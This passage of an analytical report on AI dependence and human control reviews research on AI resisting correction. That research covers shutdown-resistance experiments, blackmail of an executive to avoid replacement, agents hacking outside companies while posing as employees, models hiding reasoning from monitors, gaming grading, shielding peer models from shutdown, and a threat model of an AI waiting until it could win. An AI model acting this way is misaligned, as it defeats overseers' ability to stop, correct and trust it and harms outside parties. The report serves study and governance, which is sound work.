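A fallback that relies on people works only if they can still do the job. The best-known evidence that they may lose the ability comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, which began using AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

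A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers did not randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others never to use it. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before its introduction, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed. The study is stronger evidence that doctors can lose skill within months than of how much skill they lose.

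A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe giving AI to some classes among nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints rather than answers did 127% better in practice than those without AI, and about as well in the exam.

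So the loss depends partly on how people use the tool, and it is probably harder to reverse for beginners. An experienced doctor whose attention has slipped might recover it with practice, but someone who never learned to examine a patient without AI has no earlier skill to recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term *enfeeblement* for when people come to depend on AI for thinking they once did themselves. A profession could become enfeebled even if its current members forgot nothing, because it stopped teaching those skills to their successors.

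### Keeping a way back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of how AI could cause a lasting catastrophe, argues that people can delegate a great deal to AI and still take it back if they keep the right to decide, have a replacement for the AI, and have institutions able to change the arrangement. It does not treat delegation in itself as a loss of control. It also argues that spare systems, a variety of suppliers and reliable fallbacks can make an automated economy more stable, and that a society's ability to recover from a disaster depends partly on how much knowledge it has preserved.

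These safeguards protect against different failures. Several services can stop because they share a weakness (a *common-mode failure*), or one can stop and bring down others that rely on it (a *cascade*). Nobody has published the cause of the 3 September faults, so they may have been either. Microsoft's November fault did spread in one respect, since Protos reports that it also broke the links that feed Microsoft customers' data to OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. Buying a second AI model protects against a fault in the first, but not against the loss of something both use. Trained staff who can work without AI protect against both.

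Companies have weak financial reasons to keep staff who can do the work without AI. Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle claims and would lose $20,000 for each day without it. If a few employees still practise settling claims by hand, they can restore the service in five days, and the insurer loses $100,000. If nobody does, hiring and training take 60 days, and the insurer loses $1.2 million. Keeping people in practice saves $1.1 million in a long stoppage. But if the chance of such a stoppage is 2% a year, the average saving is $22,000 a year, and an insurer for which the practice costs $50,000 a year will drop it.

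All these numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate gets worse if every insurer reasons this way and uses the same model. After a long failure, all of them would be trying to hire the same few people, and the 60 days might become a year. A regulator therefore has a reason, which no single company has, to require practice. There is again a precedent in aviation, where the FAA has urged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

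People can also become unable to take work back from machines because the amount of work has grown. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. If the monitors failed, Anthropic's staff couldn't take over, because reviewing a billion decisions at one minute each would take about 100,000 people working full-time for a month. The company's only realistic fallback is to stop the agents, which works as long as the work can wait and the agents do stop.

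### Chips, power and repairs

AI systems depend on people most heavily for physical work. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, electricity would probably fail first. Data centres have batteries that last minutes and usually enough diesel for a few days at most. After that they need a grid, which needs people to supply fuel, balance the load and mend lines after storms. Solar panels next to a data centre could keep part of it running for much longer, until something broke that software couldn't fix.

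Most of the chips would keep working for years without being replaced. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. About 220 came from faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, if all these faults had been permanent and nobody had replaced anything, Meta would have lost about 9% of the chips in a year and nearly 40% in five. Software handled almost all the interruptions, and engineers had to do substantial work only three times. A data centre with a secure supply of power might therefore run for years with very few people, though cooling pumps and network cables fail too.

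AI systems could not make new chips without people. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and its latest model arrives in about 250 crates and takes about 250 engineers six months to install. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, uses such machines to make most of the world's advanced chips. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a long stoppage at either company would slow the growth of AI everywhere. That growth also requires electricians and builders to put up new data centres, and paying customers to fund it.

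Robots could eventually do this work, but they are far behind software. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Nearly all repeat a few movements in places that engineers have arranged around them. Humanoid robots are more flexible but still new to factories. By November 2025, the company Figure had used them for about eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. Their forearms failed more often than any other part, and people repaired them.

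Loading the same parts all day is much easier for a robot than tracing a fault through a building full of cables. Engineers could make the work easier by designing data centres for robots, with parts that slide out like drawers. This would make AI systems less dependent on people without any great advance in robotics, and companies short of technicians have good reason to try it.

### Research

AI's dependence on people is falling fastest in research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and that it led or worked closely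 with people on more than 90% that month but did none of the work fully autonomously. These figures are based on internal records such as Slack messages, which Anthropic's own models rated, so the company and its models helped judge their own progress.

Supervision is easier to replace in some tasks than in others. Researchers spend much of their day deciding what to try next. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researchers' judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But when Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

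METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out whether help from AI was speeding up the company's progress. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause.

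The estimate has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The tests behind the estimate favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. People answered them quickly, and a twelvefold increase in one person's output does not necessarily make the whole company faster.

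METR's numbers let us apply the test of stopping to both sides. If the old pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would fall to about 1.2. Anthropic would lose 40% of its speed but still progress faster than it used to, unless its researchers had grown so used to Claude that they worked worse alone than before. Without people, research would nearly stop once the agents finished the tasks they had. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR found that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". So AI still depends on researchers more than they depend on it, even at one of the companies that has gone furthest in automating its work.

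### What wages can and can't reveal

If machines depended less on people across the economy, wages should make up a smaller share of income. People who fear gradual disempowerment expect this, among other changes. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

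This is a rough indicator at best. The share was already falling in the early 2000s, long before language models, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The AI boom can also lower the share without replacing any workers, because a chip maker's rising profits add to total income but hardly at all to wages. Self-employment affects it too, since a plumber who leaves a firm to work alone may earn just as much, but statisticians no longer count the money as employees' pay.

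The share also measures what people earn, not how much they are needed. The technicians who keep a data centre cool earn a tiny part of national income, but the building would overheat without them.

### Which dependence is changing faster

People's dependence on AI is probably growing faster than AI's dependence on people is shrinking. A company can hand its programming over to AI agents within two years, and its new recruits may never learn to work without them. AI systems need research, chips, power and repairs all at once. If they could do 90% of the research alone but only 5% of the repairs, their output without people would eventually fall towards the lower figure. AI's ability to operate without people for decades is therefore still close to zero, far below the level at which, in Mohseni's model, trade with people would stop being worthwhile.

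This could change, because AI is taking over research faster than any part of the physical supply chain, and better research may lead to better robots. METR saw no clear obstacle to AI improving over the following year, though it was not confident about that.

Regular statistics leave out much of what matters most for control. Surveys record how many people use AI, but not how many could still do their jobs without it, or how long a bank or hospital could keep going without it. The figures on automated research come mainly from one company, and no comparable index tracks how long a data centre could run unattended. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the data needed to track AI's effects are struggling to keep pace with the technology. Hospitals could fill part of the gap by turning off their AI for a few days each year and recording what their staff missed. The Polish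 study came close to this only because the clinics continued to perform some examinations without AI.

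## Whether AI systems resist human correction

AI systems can't yet make a chip or repair a power line without people, but they could still act against the people directing them. The predicted clash can't happen unless they do. Instrumental pressure is a reason to expect this, since a system that is off can't finish its task. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving AI models tasks and then trying to stop them.

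### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues gave each model a series of maths problems, which it had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut down the machine. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the problems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the team ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and that some resisted in up to 97% of trials.

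How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88–95% of the time when they had no instruction to allow it. That is not very surprising, because their only task was to solve the problems. When the user's message told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

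Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that this was a single task in which resisting harmed nobody, and that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The first point is fair, but the second holds only when the instruction is in the user's message. Most models resisted more when Palisade moved it to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank the user's message. OpenAI's small o4-mini model, for example, still resisted in 23.4% of 1,000 runs with the instruction in the system prompt. Developers therefore can't judge how well an instruction will work by how much authority it is supposed to have.

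### What clearer instructions changed

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. Under its stricter measure, a model failed unless it went straight on to the request that triggered the shutdown, so a model that looked around first and then complied also failed.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
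|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The clearer instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. A participant in a one-week research project run by BlueDot, which offers courses on AI safety, then tried the clearer instructions in Palisade's original set-up. Resistance by o4-mini fell from about 15% of runs to zero, with 100 runs for each version.

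The DeepMind team concluded that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, and that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. The last row of the table best supports this, because a system that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after the task as during it. But instrumental pressure would produce the same result. Russell's coffee robot, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off only until it has delivered the coffee.

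A commenter on the post made a related objection, that the models may have recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them but given more weight to an explicit order. If so, developers would have to explicitly forbid every harmful shortcut a model might find useful, and nobody can list them all. Another commenter argued that reasoning about one maths task explains all the results, without supposing a more general tendency. Tests on much longer tasks would help to settle this, since the first commenter expects training on such tasks to strengthen the tendency.

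Gemini may also have taken the shutdown message for part of the challenge. Its written reasoning raised this possibility in a third of the runs where it had no advance warning and failed to comply at once, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after a warning. Google DeepMind still considers the behaviour dangerous, because an agent that misreads its instructions can do harm that neither it nor its user intended.

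### Blackmail in an invented company

Ambiguous instructions are a weaker explanation for the results of a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic's researchers called "extremely contrived", most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

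The main version was contrived too. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, points out in *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* that Anthropic's prompt ruled out alternatives such as appealing to the chief executive. The 96% therefore measures how often a model chose blackmail when it had almost no other way to avoid replacement, not how often it would do so in an ordinary office. When Scale AI wrote its own version, Claude Opus 4 recognised it as a test straight away, and the testers had to revise the emails several times before it stopped mentioning this in its reasoning. Scale AI's results differed notably from Anthropic's.

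The secret affair and five o'clock deadline also resemble the plot of a thriller, so the models may have been playing the part that the story seemed to call for. Anthropic has some evidence against this. When its researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. What a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour, but this result suggests that suspecting a test makes models behave better. Even an agent that was only playing a blackmailer would send a real threat if it had a working email account.

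Rates are much lower without the pressure. Perez, a law professor, cites a 2026 set of realistic, harmless scenarios in which models misbehaved in 15.8% of cases about avoiding shutdown and 26% of cases about saving effort. He adds that nobody has measured how often models do either in real use.

### A stop request that the model can check

A newer experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), uses no invented plot. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work and recorded what a model did next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 trials. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

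The models failed to stop in 0.8% and 3.6% of trials on two collections of standard test tasks, and in 1.4% of trials based on real developers' sessions. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed in no more than 0.3% of trials in any collection. These rates are far below those Palisade found, but the difference doesn't show how much models have improved, because these models were asked directly to stop, while the models in Palisade's tests had to trigger their own shutdown.

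Biyani and colleagues also ran the test without the signature check, with 300 trials per model on each of the two standard collections. In a third version, they hid a stop request in a file the agent was reading for its task. A model should ignore this request, because anyone could have put it there. The table gives the results for the collection with the most failures.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
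|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a model that keeps working when told to stop may be defying its operator or sensibly ignoring a stranger. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests and all but one of the hidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, whoever asked. Too much obedience has already caused trouble in practice. Perez describes an agent that deleted its files, handed over its administrator's rights and shut itself down because a stranger posing as its owner told it to.

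Models sometimes resist correction even after verifying who is asking. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi, for instance, postponed one shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. However, in 18.5% of all failures in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but picked the option for postponing, so the count includes some mistakes that are hardly resistance.

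The developers' sessions are also harder to recognise as tests than the standard tasks are. Two other AI models rated how much they looked like a test and gave them an average score of 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 for records of real use. The standard tasks scored about 0.95 or higher. The low failure rate in the developers' sessions is therefore hard to attribute to the models behaving well because they recognised a test, although they might notice things that the judges missed.

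Even a low rate matters when there are many agents. If 0.3% of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform ignored an order to stop, about 90 would still be running, though a second order might stop them. The experiment also begins only after a request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

### Tests built to tempt Gemini 4 Argon

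Google tested Gemini 4 Argon, the model it released in October 2026, for a more deliberate kind of resistance. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

This negative result is harder to interpret because Argon often notices when it is in a test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Argon notices tests much more often than earlier Gemini models and that the evidence on how this affects its behaviour is mixed. In one example he quotes, Argon decides against sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason might not apply when Argon thinks it is not being tested.

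Argon agents behaved very differently in tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside company, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*. The testers gave them the impossible task of obtaining the official answers to maths problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began trying to get into the systems of Epoch AI, the research group behind the maths test. They posed as its employees and kept going when they met barriers. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Epoch AI has not independently confirmed which models were involved.

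These agents were following orders, so the episode provides little evidence about whether they would have accepted correction from Trajectory Labs. It does show that an agent can obey the people who gave it a task and still act against anyone else who obstructs it.

### When a test reached three real companies

Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that an earlier Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies by mistake in May 2026. Irregular, another outside tester, had asked it to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the model had internet access it was not supposed to have.

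Google says the model mistook these systems for part of the exercise and stopped in all three cases when it detected the mistake. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google also says that the companies suffered no harm and that the behaviour was not a case of misalignment. Google confirmed the incidents only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that it didn't need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended.

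If Google's account is right, the incident is evidence against the idea that a capable agent will continue regardless of what people want. But the barrier that should have kept Gemini offline had failed, so the three companies were unknowingly relying on the model's judgement. Other models may judge differently. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Claude, in a similar incident, did not stop when it realised it was accessing a real company's systems. There is no evidence in either case that the model refused a person's order to stop.

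### What insiders say about unreleased models

The most capable systems are the hardest for outsiders to assess, because companies use them internally before releasing them or never release them. On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described tests in which keeping control had become "difficult or, at times, impossible". Some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

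Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that insiders partly blame reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for passing tests and can teach them to cheat. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment.

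Two dozen people with inside knowledge deserve to be taken seriously, but their anonymous descriptions are much harder to assess than an experiment. "Impossible" might mean that nobody could stop a model, which would be far more alarming than if nobody could stop it from breaking a particular rule.

The claim about hidden reasoning is easier to believe because Google has measured something similar. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa report that shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This could happen without a plan to deceive anyone, because training had penalised the model for mentioning shortcuts.

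### Why willingness to resist is not the power to win

The experiments measure what a system tends to do when it has the opportunity. They provide good evidence that current models sometimes put a task ahead of an order to stop, but only weak evidence that any of them values its own survival. They provide much less evidence about what a system is able to do, because the researchers supplied the opportunity. Palisade put the shutdown mechanism within the model's reach, and Anthropic supplied both the secret and the email account. To win a conflict, a system would have to keep running after people noticed and began to cut it off.

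Perez points out that a model only produces output, which a separate program turns into action. People can stop that program by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. This is too reassuring if agents can take over the computers that run them, as OpenAI's did during their test in the summer of 2026. But when some of those agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, its security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

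That defence relied on AI systems that worked for their owners against other AI systems, so it would be weaker if AI systems protected one another. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes experiments in which some models shielded others from shutdown, for example by inflating the other models' scores, often without any explicit incentive.

Low rates of resistance today are also limited evidence about how stronger systems would behave. The calculations based on Saklakov's confrontation model showed that a patient system may do better to wait until it is more likely to succeed. Present models would gain little from a conflict they would almost certainly lose. Researchers could try to convince a model in a test that it would win, but a more capable model is more likely to recognize the deception.

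## Whether people can still slow or limit AI

If a capable AI that wanted to resist people would wait until it could win, people have their best chance to limit AI before then. Conflict is inevitable in the strong sense only if people can't use that chance, and some of those building AI seem to think that they can't. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the science writer Ruxandra Teslo, who found "a feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among AI's creators. She said some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

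### Does technology follow its own path?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul developed the best-known theory behind this feeling in *The Technological Society* (1954). The book is about *technique*, his term for every method people have reasoned out to get a result as efficiently as possible, in offices and armies as much as in factories. Ellul argued that when someone finds a more efficient method, others adopt it almost automatically. A surgeon who learns of a better operation has little choice but to perform it, because she could not justify the old one. New methods also cause problems that people solve with more methods, as cars led to traffic lights, so technique keeps growing even though nobody directs it.

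*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Ellul came close to this view, but in a foreword to the American edition he denied being a fatalist. He was describing what would happen if people did not recognize the process and resist it.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner was more cautious. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he rejected the idea that machines have a will of their own and asked why people so often feel that they do. Part of his answer was drift, in which many separate choices add up to a result that nobody chose. He also thought that large systems depend on other things to work. Cars are little use without roads, filling stations and oil, so people who want cars end up wanting those too, and they gradually adjust their aims to suit the means they have. This is close to the self-reinforcing dependence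 behind gradual disempowerment, but Winner thought people could investigate and change it. He suggested temporarily disconnecting parts of a system to find out how much anyone needed them.

Historians and sociologists have replied with cases in which money and politics determined which machine won. In the 1920s, American households could buy silent gas refrigerators. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that electric ones won largely because General Electric and other big companies spent far more on developing and selling them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie similarly found that nuclear missiles became more accurate because particular people in the armed forces and laboratories pushed for accuracy, not because missiles naturally develop that way.

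These histories show that technology can take more than one path. They are weaker evidence that a society can do without a machine altogether, since households got a refrigerator either way. Doing without a machine is hardest when a rival is unwilling to do the same.

### Why a company might race against its own wishes

Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to hold back or race. The first table shows what either developer gets, in invented units, depending on what its rival does.

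| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 2 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein see between people and AI. Each developer gets 2 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 6 each they would get if neither raced.

In the second table, only the payoff from racing alone changes, falling from 8 to 4 because the winner might lose control of what it has built.

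| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Now each developer prefers to hold back if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. A developer that thinks its rival is 40% likely to hold back can expect 2.4 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it races. At 70%, it can expect 4.2 from restraint and 3.4 from racing, so it holds back.

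Verification can solve the second problem without penalties, because neither developer wants to race once inspectors show that the other is holding back. In the first table, a developer with the same proof can still get 8 instead of 6 by racing, so inspection helps only if developers caught racing are penalized. A fine of 10 is enough if inspectors catch more than 20% of those who race, while a fine of 3 works only if they catch more than two-thirds.

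If developers face the same choice repeatedly, the rival's response can deter cheating in place of a fine. Over five rounds, two developers that always hold back get 30 each. One that breaks the agreement gets 8 a round until its rival notices and starts racing too, and 2 a round after that. If the rival notices after one round, the cheat gets only 16, but if it takes four rounds, the cheat gets 34, which is more than it would have got by holding back. An agreement that would survive with fast detection can therefore fail if detection is slow. Even fast detection isn't enough if a single round's lead lets the cheat win permanently.

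Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts AI companies in the first table. But its description, in which everyone may be safer slowing down together and anyone who slows alone risks defeat, fits both tables. The tables differ in whether a company would still race if it knew that all its rivals had stopped. The heads of the leading companies talk as if they would not. That is only modest evidence, because a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to think it would stop.

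### When people have held back

In 1969 President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. He gave up little, since germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and the United States already had nuclear weapons. A 1972 international convention banned the weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built a huge programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a leader of the programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their abandoned sites in 1991. If others in Moscow believed the same, inspections might have removed one of their reasons for cheating.

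Scientists have so far had more success limiting human germline editing, which changes genes that children will pass on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way until it was safe and society broadly agreed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody is known to have followed him in the next few years. But few people had much to gain by doing so, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can avoid it by screening their embryos. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, which will put more pressure on the norm against its use.

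The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. It wanted inspections and penalties in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would go first, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads, compared with about 12,000 now. Later treaties worked better partly because each side could check on the other. The two countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and under a 1987 treaty inspectors watched them destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. That treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a prohibited missile.

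Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. One reason is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues think control of advanced chips could limit the spread of AI in the same way. The comparison is fairly good for now, since very few companies can make the chips and a large data centre is difficult to hide. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing.

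Biological weapons and germline editing were easier to give up mainly because those who had to hold back expected to gain little from them, whereas companies and governments expect to gain a great deal from AI. In this respect AI looks more like nuclear arms, which governments limited only after they had built enough to destroy each other. If limits on AI came as late, people might already have lost control.

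### What companies promised in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to use those tools. Building the tools first makes sense if verification takes years to develop, but limiting the request in this way also let people sign who disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed.

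Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he said that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, with government help where the law prevented such agreements, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

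Verification by embedded evaluators could build trust in the second table. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some in. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes this but says that neither company gives them the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who can't see everything may still catch a company breaking its word, but is less able to assure a rival that the company has kept it.

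On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, and that Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the meeting but did not sign. These measures might make a company more careful, but they don't require it to develop AI more slowly.

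### How much time did Anthropic's delay buy?

The clearest case of a company acting on its promise came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

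The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals have not stopped.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming the delay. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. Its author still believes that the company postponed something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models in November.

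Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research more capable ones, and Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

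So even the compulsory version would produce a delay of only about four months, compared with the year or two Amodei hoped for. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they could share its mistakes. If AI speeds up research less than the group assumes, the delays could be quite different. Even so, the estimates suggest that the announced length of a slowdown is a poor guide to how much delay it would produce.

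### What would bind a company that changed its mind

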